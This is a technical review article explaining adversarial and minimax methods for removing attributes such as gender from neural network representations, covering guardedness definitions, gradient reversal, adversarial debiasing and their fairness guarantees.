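# Adversarial and minimax methods for removing information from learned representations

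## What it means to remove an attribute from a representation

Concept erasure, or attribute removal, means changing the vectors inside a machine-learning model so that they no longer reveal a chosen property, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Adversarial methods train one model to alter the vectors and a second to predict the property from the altered vectors. The first keeps adjusting the vectors until the second does no better than guessing. Researchers began using these methods in the mid-2010s, mostly on tabular data and images, and soon applied them to text.

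A neural network that classifies text usually has two parts. An encoder turns the text into a vector of numbers, the representation X, and a classifier predicts the task label Y from X. X tends to encode more than Y requires, and the target attribute Z is the extra property someone wants to remove. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on DeepMoji, an encoder trained only to guess which emoji fits a tweet. They trained new classifiers on its frozen vectors, and these predicted the author's race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age bracket with 67.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on frozen vectors to find out what they encode is called a probe.

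The standard test case is a set of 397,340 short online biographies covering 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The opening sentence supplies the profession, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest. In one invented example, the hidden first sentence says that Nancy Lee is a registered nurse, and the classifier sees only her university and her experience with surgery patients and diabetes. The researchers infer gender from the pronouns and treat it as binary, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Here Y is profession, Z is gender, and X is whatever vector a network computes from the text. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear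 Concept Erasure and Steering*, still use the dataset for their main result.

People want to remove Z for different reasons. In the biographies example, the reason is fairness, since a recruiting tool that uses X could treat equally qualified men and women differently. Another reason is privacy, which matters more as organisations store and share vectors instead of documents. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, study hospital summarisation systems whose internal vectors may be passed to search or auditing tools while the notes themselves stay restricted. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, worry about shared chest X-ray vectors that show whether a patient has a chest tube. Engineers sometimes want an encoder that ignores the language or source of a text, so that a classifier trained on one domain works on another. Interpretability researchers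 remove a property to test whether a model relies on it.

### Where removal happens, and who the players are

Training-time removal changes the encoder itself. While a classifier learns to predict Z from the representation, the encoder is trained to make Z harder to predict and keep Y easy to predict. This is usually done by gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the training signal from the classifier. Post-hoc erasure leaves the network unchanged, so it suits anyone who has a model's vectors but cannot retrain it. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) starts from fixed vectors, such as those from the language encoder BERT, and learns a separate function r such that r(X) no longer predicts Z but otherwise preserves as much of X as possible. The drawback is that r has to work with whatever geometry the encoder produced.

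An attribute is removed from a particular vector and may still be predictable from others. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model until the race in a patient's record was close to unpredictable from the vector at the last token of the prompt, but race remained substantially easier to predict from the average of the vectors at all the prompt's tokens.

The vocabulary is a mess. For Elazar and Goldberg, the "adversary" is the classifier that tries to predict Z during training. For Ravfogel and colleagues it is the projection that hides Z, which is the opposite player. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, go back to using it for the predictor. Three plainer names avoid the problem:

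- The eraser is whatever changes the representation: an encoder during training, or a function r afterwards.
- The attribute classifier tries to predict Z while the game is running.
- The attacker is a new classifier that someone trains on the finished representation, to test whether Z is still predictable. Its accuracy above guessing is the leakage.

### Independence, guardedness and a failed classifier

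"The representation no longer contains gender" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in strength.

Removing an attribute Z from a representation X can mean making X and Z statistically independent. If Z is gender, the distribution of X is then the same for women and men. The mutual information I(X; Z) is zero, and no attacker, however large or well trained, can predict Z from X better than by guessing. Simai and colleagues define erasure this way.

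Removing an attribute, such as gender, from a representation can mean achieving guardedness, which holds when no classifier in a stated class, such as all linear classifiers, predicts the attribute from the representation better than a classifier that ignores the representation. The representation may still encode gender in a form that no classifier in that class can use.

Removing an attribute can also mean only that one classifier, trained once with one set of settings, failed to predict it. This failure is what an experiment observes, and it may have nothing to do with the representation. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari and colleagues (2026) attribute earlier failures of this kind mainly to the difficulty of training the classifiers, and say the sensitive information was still present.

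Independence implies guardedness against every class, and guardedness implies that every classifier in the class fails. Neither implication holds in reverse. An eraser fitted to achieve linear guardedness achieves it on the fitting data but, as He and colleagues note, not necessarily on new data from the same population.

### Guardedness as a max–min condition

An exact definition needs a baseline. Take a loss function L, which scores a prediction against the true Z, and a predictor that outputs the same value b for every biography. The lowest expected loss such a predictor can reach is the trivially attainable loss:

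$$L_\tau = \inf_{b}\; \mathbb{E}\,[L(b, Z)]$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the right answer. For this loss, the best constant prediction is the proportion of each gender in the data, and the trivially attainable loss equals the entropy of Z. If the data contain as many women as men, that entropy is ln 2, about 0.693.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define guardedness as the outcome of a game. Let V be a class of classifiers η with parameters θ. Then X guards Z against V if, for every loss L in a chosen set,

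$$X \in \underset{X'}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \inf_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[L(\eta(X';\theta), Z)]$$

In the formula, the eraser first chooses a representation X′ from all random vectors of the same dimension with a finite mean. The attribute classifier then picks the θ with the lowest loss on that X′. The eraser chooses X′ to make this lowest loss as high as possible.

The value of this game is the trivially attainable loss. If V contains the constant predictors, the attribute classifier can always use the best of them, so its minimum loss is never higher than the trivial one. If the eraser replaces every biography with the zero vector, the classifier can only make constant predictions, so its minimum loss equals the trivial one. So X guards Z exactly when no classifier in V achieves a loss below the trivially attainable loss.

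The zero vector guards every attribute but is useless. The definition allows it because it doesn't require any other information to be preserved. Practical methods must also require either that Y stays predictable or that the edited vector stays near the original.

A larger V makes the condition harder to meet. If V contains every function and the loss is cross-entropy, guardedness means that X and Z are independent. If V contains only linear predictors b + WX and the condition must hold under every convex loss, it is called linear guardedness. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to X having the same mean vector in every class of Z. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell had earlier used an approximate version, which requires the V-information to stay under a small number ε. V-information is how far the best classifier in V can use X to reduce cross-entropy below the trivial level.

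The choice of loss also matters, because people usually report accuracy, which is not a convex loss. The same authors describe a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability only slightly above one half. If that probability is 0.51, the cross-entropy is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 from always predicting one half, yet the accuracy is 100%. They therefore define a separate, accuracy-based form of guardedness.

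### Four clusters that separate the definitions

Suppose X has two coordinates and the biographies fall into four equally common clusters. Women's biographies are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In this exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, gender depends on whether the signs of the two coordinates agree, and neither coordinate alone gives any information about it. The mean of X is (0, 0) for both genders.

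A linear predictor gives each point a score b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The two female clusters get b + (w₁ + w₂) and b − (w₁ + w₂), which average to b. The two male clusters get b + (w₁ − w₂) and b − (w₁ − w₂), which also average to b. Under a convex loss, the average loss at two scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Replacing every score with b therefore never raises the average loss, so no linear predictor does better than a constant, and linear guardedness holds perfectly.

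A network with two hidden units can still recover gender. The units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂), and their sum is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man. The mutual information between X and Z is one bit, the maximum for a binary attribute, so the vectors keep all the information about gender even though they are linearly guarded.

In this example, the linear rule "predict woman if x₁ + x₂ > 1" still gets three of the four clusters right, for 75% accuracy. Logistic regression trained to its optimum would not find that rule, because under cross-entropy the errors on the fourth cluster cancel any gain on the other three. Linear guardedness therefore means that no linear predictor does better than the best constant prediction under any convex loss, but a linear decision rule can still exceed 50% accuracy.

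Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell use a similar picture to show how a later task can make Z recoverable again. A four-class softmax classifier, which picks the label with the highest linear score, can identify the quadrant a point lies in, and the quadrant reveals the gender.

Similar patterns may be common, although this one looks contrived. For example, x₁ could represent profession, with nurses at 1 and surgeons at −1. A high x₂ would then indicate a woman among nurses and a man among surgeons, and the two signals would cancel over the whole population. He and colleagues tested four image encoders on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In all four encoders, the sensitive attribute was still predictable among images with the same task label after linear erasure over the whole population.

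### Fairness of the predictions

Guardedness is a property of X, whereas fairness criteria apply to the prediction Ŷ that a task classifier makes from X. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the criteria that recur in this literature.

Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of Z, so the classifier must label the same share of women and men as nurses. Hardt and his co-authors object that a careless system can satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other in equal proportions, and that it rules out a perfect classifier whenever Y and Z are correlated, as profession and gender are. They propose equalized odds, which requires Ŷ to be independent of Z given the true Y. The classifier must then recognise female and male nurses at the same rate, and must mislabel women and men who are not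 nurses at the same rate. Equality of opportunity requires only the equal rates for actual nurses.

The TPR gap, for true positive rate, measures how far a classifier is from equality of opportunity in a profession y:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{y} = P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{woman}, Y = y) - P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{man}, Y = y)$$

Belrose and colleagues summarise the gap across all professions by its root mean square. Small gaps can worsen an existing imbalance. If women are 20% of surgeons and a classifier correctly identifies half of the female surgeons but three quarters of the male ones, women make up only about 14% of the surgeons it correctly identifies.

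De-Arteaga and colleagues tried deleting first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training. Accuracy held up, and the gaps shrank but did not close. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for a classifier based on word occurrence, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for a recurrent neural network. The remaining words evidently still carry information about gender, which is why people try to remove it from the representation instead.

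If X and Z are fully independent, any classifier applied to X satisfies demographic parity. Independence does not guarantee equalized odds, even on data balanced for both Y and Z, although Elazar and Goldberg argue that it does. Suppose half the women and half the men are nurses. Among women, a classifier correctly labels 90% of the nurses and mislabels 10% of the others as nurses; among men, the figures are 70% and 30%. The classifier labels exactly half of each group as nurses, so its output is independent of gender, and so is a representation consisting only of that output. The TPR gap between women and men is still 20 points.

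Linear guardedness guarantees even less. Belrose and colleagues show that it makes the average score of every linear predictor equal across groups. Decisions made by comparing each score to a threshold can still differ between groups. In the four-cluster example, x₁ + x₂ averages zero for both women and men, but the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 selects half of the women and none of the men.

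## Training an encoder against an attribute classifier

Training-time removal trains three networks together: the encoder, with parameters θ, a task classifier with parameters φ, and the attribute classifier with parameters ω. Write L_Y and L_Z for the average losses of the two classifiers, usually cross-entropy. The joint objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\max_{\omega}\;\; L_Y(\theta,\phi)\;-\;\lambda\,L_Z(\theta,\omega)$$

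Because of the minus sign, maximizing over ω minimizes L_Z, so the attribute classifier trains like any other classifier. The encoder minimizes the whole expression, so it tries to lower the task loss and raise the attribute classifier's loss, with λ setting the weight of the second goal relative to the first. Without the task term, this is the max–min game that defines guardedness, except that the eraser can only choose among the representations its encoder can produce.

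### One update, done two ways

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, showed that standard training software can handle this objective with one extra layer, the gradient reversal layer, placed between the encoder and the attribute classifier. One update goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes X for a small batch of inputs. The reversal layer passes X on unchanged, and both classifiers make their predictions.
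2. The software computes L_Y and L_Z and works backwards through the networks to find the gradient of each loss.
3. Each classifier takes a step that lowers its own loss.
4. The reversal layer multiplies the gradient of L_Z by −λ on its way back to the encoder. With learning rate μ, the encoder's step is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial\theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_Z}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

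Suppose X is a single number, equal to 2 for one woman's biography. The attribute classifier multiplies X by a weight of 0.5 and uses the logistic function to convert the result, 1, into a probability of "woman". That probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The gradient of the loss is −0.54 for the weight and −0.13 for X, so ordinary gradient descent would increase both, and either increase would raise the predicted probability of "woman". The classifier increases its weight in this way. With λ = 1, the encoder receives the gradient for X with its sign reversed, +0.13, and so moves X down towards zero, where the classifier's output is 0.5.

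In this scheme λ scales only the gradient that the attribute classifier passes back to the encoder, so the classifier learns at full speed even when λ is zero. Because an untrained classifier's gradients are mostly noise, Ganin and Lempitsky start λ at 0 and raise it along a curve that reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

The encoder and attribute classifier can instead be trained in turns. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) freeze the encoder on one batch and update the classifier, then freeze the classifier on the next batch and update everything else. They found it hard to keep the two balanced. A poor classifier's gradients don't help the encoder, and a very good classifier's gradients nearly vanish. If the score in the example above were 10 instead of 1, the gradient at the score would shrink from −0.27 to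 about −0.00005, so the encoder learns least when Z is easiest to predict. Edwards and Storkey tried skipping the classifier's turn when its accuracy was above 90% and the encoder's turn when the classifier's accuracy was below 60%, which sometimes helped. Ganin and Lempitsky mention training the encoder to lower the classifier's loss on swapped labels instead. This should give stronger gradients early on, but they saw no significant improvement.

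### What the first systems removed

Ganin and Lempitsky wanted to remove information about an image's domain from its representation, so Z was the domain. They had labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain. In one test, the source was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, and the target was digits blended into colour photographs. A network trained on the source alone classified 57% of the target digits correctly. Adding the domain classifier raised this to 81%, and training on labelled target images gave 99%. The method did not help a network trained on MNIST classify photographed house numbers.

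The reason to expect hiding the domain to help is a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) explains in detail. The theorem bounds a classifier's error on the target domain by the sum of its error on the source domain, a measure of how well classifiers of a given class can tell the domains apart, and terms for sample size and for the lowest combined error any single classifier achieves on the two domains. Training the encoder to hide the domain reduces the second term, but this doesn't help if no single classifier works on both domains.

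Edwards and Storkey applied the idea to fairness. They removed gender from the census records in the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and race from hospital records, where the task is to predict readmission. They also removed text stamped across photographs of faces, using the edited photograph itself as the representation. Training required some photographs with text and some without, but did not require both versions of the same photograph.

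Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, used one three-player objective to remove age or gender from personal records, the source language from a translation system's sentence vectors, and the direction of the light from face photographs. Their encoder receives Z, the attribute to be removed, as an extra input. They explain that a word's meaning can depend on its language ("gift" means "poison" in German), so the encoder needs the language as an input to produce a representation of meaning that doesn't depend on it. Translation from French improved slightly, from 35.5 to 36.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On the photographs, accuracy in identifying the person was 89%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. A classifier trained to identify the lighting direction was right 96% of the time on the original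 images and 57% on the representation, which still leaked a lot of information about the lighting, since guessing among the five directions would be right 20% of the time.

### What an optimal attribute classifier would guarantee

Suppose the encoder is fixed and the attribute classifier can output any probabilities q(Z | X). Its expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[-\log q(Z\mid X)] \;=\; H(Z\mid X)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X)\big)\big]$$

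The conditional entropy H(Z | X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows X, and it depends only on the encoder. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when they match. The best classifier therefore outputs the true P(Z | X), and its loss is exactly H(Z | X). Xie and colleagues prove the same thing with Lagrange multipliers. An optimal task classifier likewise has loss H(Y | X), so the encoder's problem becomes

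$$\min_{\theta}\;\; H(Y\mid X)\;-\;\lambda\,H(Z\mid X)$$

On average, knowing X cannot increase uncertainty about Z, so H(Z | X) is at most H(Z), and the two are equal exactly when X and Z are independent. The difference between them is the mutual information I(X; Z). An encoder that raises an optimal classifier's loss to H(Z), the lowest loss attainable without X, has therefore made X and Z independent.

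This assumes that the attribute classifier is optimal after every change to the encoder, but in practice the classifier takes only a single gradient step each time. Any shortfall appears in the KL term and adds to the classifier's loss. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021) point out in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* that an imperfect classifier's loss is never below the optimal one, so an imperfect classifier can only make removal look better than it is. To avoid this, they use attribute classifiers simple enough to solve exactly.

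The classifier must also be flexible enough to represent P(Z | X). In the four-cluster example, the best linear classifier has a loss of ln 2 even though H(Z | X) is zero. An encoder trained against this classifier would appear to have removed Z already, so training would not change it. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) acknowledges that its own method has this limitation, since an encoder trained against a weak adversary may leave information that a stronger one can find.

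The expectations are over the whole population, but training uses a finite sample. The argument also leaves open whether gradient steps reach the optimum and whether a game between real networks has a stable solution.

### The effect of λ

Xie and colleagues argue that when Y and Z are independent, as a person's identity and the lighting are, a flexible enough encoder can satisfy both terms at once and λ hardly matters. λ matters a great deal when the attributes are correlated, as profession and gender are. In the extreme case, Z = Y, the ideal objective reduces to (1 − λ) H(Y | X). The best encoder then reveals Y completely if λ is below 1 and outputs a constant if λ is above 1.

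Increasing the weight of the attribute term has a more gradual effect with real attributes. On the Adult data, Edwards and Storkey varied this weight relative to that of the task term and measured the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions. The difference fell roughly linearly as the weight grew, until further increases had little effect. Sadeghi and colleagues interpret λ as the multiplier on a constraint. The encoder minimizes task loss while keeping the best attribute classifier's loss at or above a chosen value α. This α is easier to interpret than λ, whose useful values vary between problems. Xie and colleagues set λ to 1 for personal records, 2 for faces and 8 for translation.

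### A bound on every later classifier

Someone who publishes representations cannot know what others will train on them. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, prove that an optimal attribute classifier nevertheless limits how unfair those later classifiers can be. Let Z be 0 for men and 1 for women, and let g be any yes-or-no classifier applied to X. Its demographic-parity gap Δ(g) is the difference between the rates at which it says yes to men and to women. Score an attribute classifier h by

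$$A(h) = P(h=0\mid Z=0) + P(h=1\mid Z=1) - 1$$

A constant guess scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Suppose g outputs yes for 60% of men and 35% of women, a gap of 0.25. We can turn g into an attribute classifier by predicting "woman" whenever g outputs no and "man" otherwise. This classifier is right for 60% of men and 65% of women, so it scores 0.6 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.25, which equals the gap. The same construction works for every g, with the two predictions swapped if g favours women, so the best attribute classifier always scores at least Δ(g). If the best possible score on some representation is 0.05, nobody can train a classifier on it with a gap above five percentage points, even deliberately. In a second version of the theorem, the attribute classifier also receives the true Y, and the bound is on violations of equalized odds.

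Edwards and Storkey had already proved a similar bound for a restricted class of classifiers that includes the flipped version of each member. The bound applies only to later classifiers in that class. Both results also require the best attribute classifier. If a half-trained one scores 0.05, a gap of five points is possible, but the worst case may be much larger.

Madras and colleagues argue that cross-entropy is the wrong training loss when the groups differ in size. If 95% of a dataset is men, a classifier that always predicts "man" is right 95% of the time but has A(h) = 0. They instead train on a smoothed version of A, which they admit can be harder to optimize. On the Adult dataset, this loss gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy at small gaps.

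They also tested representations on tasks the encoder had never seen. Using insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, they trained an encoder to hide whether a patient was over 70 while preserving enough information to reconstruct the record. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the frozen representation to predict ten types of medical claim. On seven of the ten tasks, these classifiers came closer to equalized odds than four alternatives, including one whose adversary saw only the model's predictions. A new classifier trained to predict the age group from the representation was 76.1% accurate, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group. Accuracy on the other learned representations was 78.4% to 78.7%.

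### A classifier that is always wrong

Cross-entropy has no upper limit. With two equally common genders, a classifier that guesses has a loss of 0.693, but one that gives every correct answer a probability of only 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. An encoder trained only to raise the current classifier's loss can therefore make it do worse than guessing, by giving women the vectors that the classifier associates with men, and the reverse. Accuracy falls to 0%, yet X still reveals gender completely, because flipping the classifier's output makes it right every time.

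The derivation above rules this case out because an optimal classifier would already have flipped its predictions. A real classifier may need many steps to do so, and by then the encoder may have changed again. This also makes it harder to choose settings. Ganin and Lempitsky recommend looking for low task error together with high domain-classifier error, but with two equally common domains, an error well above 50% is evidence that the representation still contains domain information. Ganin and colleagues compute a distance between domains from the classifier's error ε as 2(1 − 2ε). This distance is 2 for a classifier that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −2 for one that is always wrong, and the domains are perfectly separable at both extremes.

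A related problem with more than two classes is that cross-entropy can be the same for a uniform output and one that favours some classes over others. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) compares the outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) for an example whose true class is the first of three. Their cross-entropy is the same because it depends only on the probability of the true class, which is 0.33 in both.

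### Training for uncertainty instead

Roy and Boddeti leave the attribute classifier's training unchanged but train the encoder to maximize the entropy of the classifier's output, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ. For two classes, the entropy is highest when each has probability one half. Outputs of 0.01 and 0.99 both have an entropy of 0.056, so the encoder gains nothing by making the classifier confidently wrong. The change makes no difference against an optimal classifier, because the expected entropy of its output is again H(Z | X), but it matters when the classifier is imperfect. The encoder's step also no longer needs Z labels, so the encoder can learn from examples without a recorded attribute.

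Roy and Boddeti tested a toy game with one weight per player. When they held the task classifier's weight at zero, training with the usual objective circled the solution, while training with the entropy objective converged. Both converged with a different form of attribute classifier. On the German credit data, switching from the usual objective to the entropy one lowered an attacker's accuracy on gender from 80.2% to 72.7% and raised task accuracy from 74.4% to 86.3%. On the face photographs, accuracy on lighting fell from 57% to 40% with no loss in recognising people.

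It is unclear how far to trust these gains. The comparison tables in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) list Roy and Boddeti's method at 80% attacker accuracy and 72% task accuracy on the credit data, and at 57% on lighting. These figures would leave the method almost no advantage.

Klein and Nabi propose focal entropy for attributes with many classes. With thousands of identities, an encoder can make the classifier's output look uncertain by spreading probability over people who look nothing alike. For each input, Klein and Nabi therefore split the classes of Z into a few similar ones and the rest, and maximize entropy within each group. To do well on this objective, the encoder has to make a face hard to distinguish from the faces most like it. They also divide the representation into a part they keep and a residual part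 that absorbs private information, and they discard the residual part after training.

They compared focal and plain entropy on two image datasets:

| Dataset | Task label | Attribute to hide | Task accuracy, plain / focal | Attacker accuracy, plain / focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 broad categories | 100 specific classes | 70% / 82% | 16% / 16% |
| CelebA | facial attributes | identity | 90% / 90% | 6.1% / under 1% |

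The CIFAR-100 result is better than a comparison with Klein and Nabi's ideal attacker accuracy of 1% suggests, because each broad category contains five classes. An attacker who can predict the category 82% of the time can guess randomly among its five classes and be right about 16% of the time, so there is almost nothing left to remove without hurting the task. This may also explain why plain entropy lowers accuracy there, because spreading probability evenly over all 100 classes also hides the category.

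On CelebA, an attacker with about twice the capacity of the training-time classifier raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 0.9%. Klein and Nabi also report strong results on the credit, Adult and lighting data, but for these they put all the classes of Z in the similar group, which reduces focal entropy to plain entropy, so the results must come from other parts of the method. The 62% attacker accuracy they report for gender on Adult is also hard to read as a success, because about two thirds of the people in that dataset are men and always answering "man" would be more accurate.

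### A current use in recommender systems

Recommender systems usually represent each user by a vector learned from what they have watched or bought, and these vectors often reveal gender and age. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient reversal to remove these attributes in federated recommenders, where each person's data stay on their own device and a central server combines the model updates. Because no device holds more than one user's data, methods that compare groups of users do not work here, but an attribute classifier can still train on one vector at a time.

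Early in training, the attribute classifier's predictions are mostly guesses, and reversing its gradient then disturbs the user's vector for no benefit. Li and colleagues therefore apply the reversed gradient only when the classifier predicts that user's attribute correctly. This also avoids training the vectors to make the classifier always wrong, because the reversed gradient stops as soon as the classifier gets that user wrong. On a dataset of one million film ratings, reversing the gradient throughout training hid gender about as well as this method but gave worse recommendations, and training the classifier in advance hid gender less well.

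Li and colleagues measured leakage by training attackers on the vectors of 20% of users and testing them on the rest. For one recommender, FedVAE, the attackers' balanced accuracy on gender fell from 72% to 55% (guessing gives 50%). FedVAE's top ten recommendations included the held-out film for 67% of users, down from 69%. For a second recommender, FedRAP, balanced accuracy fell only from 71% to 63%, which Li and colleagues attribute to its user representations being harder to modify.

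Federated training opens a second leak because each device uses the user's true gender to compute the attribute classifier's gradients, which it sends to the server. An attack recovered gender from those gradients alone with up to 90% accuracy on FedVAE. Li and colleagues reduced the attack's accuracy to 58% by adding random noise inside the attribute classifier.

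## Adversarial debiasing of a model's predictions

Someone who only needs fair decisions may not mind what a model's hidden vectors contain. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) therefore train the attribute classifier on the model's output instead of a hidden layer. This method is called adversarial debiasing, and its eraser is the whole prediction model. For a yes-or-no task, the output is one probability per person, so the attribute classifier can be very small. It receives the probability rather than the final decision because a hard yes or no provides no useful gradient for training the prediction model.

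### How the inputs select the fairness criterion

If the attribute classifier receives only the output Ŷ, the model can prevent it from predicting Z only by making Ŷ independent of Z, which is demographic parity. For equalized odds, Zhang and colleagues also give the classifier the true label Y. The classifier can then always use what Y reveals about Z, so the model can remove only the information about Z that Ŷ adds to Y. For equality of opportunity in one class, such as nurses, they train the attribute classifier only on people who actually belong to that class. Y and Z can also be continuous, such as income and age.

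The nurse classifier labels exactly half of each gender as nurses but recognises 90% of the female nurses and 70% of the male ones. An attribute classifier given only this output can only guess a person's gender. If it is also given the true label Y, it can learn that a real nurse whom the model missed is a man three times out of four. Its loss then falls below the lowest it could reach from Y alone, and its gradient pushes the model to close the gap between the two recognition rates. The attribute classifier needs Y only during training, so the finished model still works for people whose true label is unknown.

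### The update rule

Let W be the model's weights, L_P its task loss and L_A the attribute classifier's loss. Write g for the gradient of L_P and h for the gradient of L_A, both taken with respect to W. The attribute classifier takes ordinary gradient steps that lower L_A. The model moves its weights against this vector:

$$g - \operatorname{proj}_h g - \alpha h$$

- Moving against g lowers the task loss.
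- The projection is the part of g that lies along h, which is (g·h / h·h) h, or zero if h is zero. Subtracting it leaves a task step that, to first order, does not change L_A.
- Subtracting αh moves the weights in the direction that raises L_A, and α sets how strongly.

Suppose the model has two weights, with g = (3, 1), h = (1, 1), α = 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.1. The projection of g onto h is (2, 2). The table shows the step for three versions of the rule and the first-order change it produces in each loss.

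| Vector the model moves against | Step | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| g − αh, no projection term | (−0.275, −0.075) | −0.90 | −0.35 |
| g − proj, no α term | (−0.100, 0.100) | −0.20 | 0 |
| g − proj − αh, the full rule | (−0.075, 0.125) | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Without the projection, the model's own step lowers the attribute classifier's loss, even though the rule contains a term meant to raise it. Zhang and colleagues add the projection to prevent this. They keep the α term because gradients from small batches are noisy, so a model that only avoided helping the attribute classifier would probably still help it. But the table also shows that the full rule makes only a ninth of the progress on the task.

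The full rule in this example gives g − 2.25h, the same step as ordinary gradient reversal with λ = 2.25. The projection therefore amounts to choosing a new λ at every step, equal to α + (g·h)/(h·h). Oddly, the rule subtracts the projection even when g and h point in opposing directions. Lowering the task loss would then also raise L_A, so the subtraction removes progress that would have served both aims.

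### What the propositions prove

Proposition 1 assumes that L_A is convex in the attribute classifier's weights U, concave in the model's weights W, and continuously differentiable. It also assumes that some weights W₀ make the model's output constant, and that with some weights U₀ the attribute classifier ignores the model's output and performs as well as possible without it. If training converges to W\* and U\*, then L_A(W\*, U\*) = L_A(W\*, U₀), so the attribute classifier gains nothing from the model's output.

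The proof is a chain of four comparisons:

1. L_A(W\*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W\*, U\*). The attribute classifier has stopped moving, and under a convex loss it can stop only at its minimum.
2. L_A(W\*, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U\*). If W₀ gave a higher loss, concavity would make L_A slope upwards from W\* towards W₀, and the model would still be moving.
3. L_A(W₀, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀). When the output is constant, no weights do better than U₀.
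4. L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W\*, U₀). With U₀, the output makes no difference.

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all of its members are equal.

Propositions 2 and 3 connect this to fairness by applying the entropy argument for representations to Ŷ instead of X. Demographic parity holds if the best attribute classifier that receives only Ŷ has a loss of H(Z). Proposition 3 adds Y as an input. The best loss is then H(Z | Ŷ, Y), and equalized odds holds if this is no lower than H(Z | Y). A weaker attribute classifier gives a weaker result. With a linear regression on Ŷ and Y, for instance, we can conclude only that Ŷ has no linear relationship with Z once Y is accounted for.

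Propositions 2 and 3 are sound and need only mild assumptions. Proposition 1 is much less secure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks mostly violate its assumptions, but one of them, that L_A is concave in W, fails in simpler cases too. For example, L_A is convex in W if the model outputs a linear score and the attribute classifier is a logistic regression on that score.

### When the task and the attribute conflict

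The assumption that training converges hides a further problem. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, take the inner product of the update with h. The projection cancels the task's contribution, which leaves

$$h\cdot\big(g - \operatorname{proj}_h g - \alpha h\big) = -\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

This is why the model's step always raises L_A to first order. The equation also restricts the model's possible fixed points. At an exact fixed point the update is the zero vector, so the left side is zero and h must be zero. The projection is then zero by definition, which leaves only g in the update, so g must be zero too.

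The model can therefore stop changing only where its task loss is stationary, just as it would without an attribute classifier. For logistic regression, that point is the ordinary, most accurate fit. If this fit reveals gender, it cannot be the fair endpoint that Proposition 1 describes, so under the proposition's assumptions the update rule has no fixed point. The guarantee applies only when the best model for the task is already fair, but people want debiasing when accuracy and fairness conflict. Gradient reversal with a fixed λ can instead stop where g = λh, at a compromise that usually leaves some leakage.

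In a model with a single weight, g and h are single numbers, so whenever h is nonzero, the projection of g onto h is all of g and the update is just −αh. The task gradient g affects the update only when h is exactly zero, and then it applies in full. Such a model can hover around a fair compromise without settling on it. Zhang and colleagues shrink the learning rate in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the steps, and let α grow as √t. This damps the movement, but tiny steps can make the weights nearly stop changing even if they are not at a fixed point.

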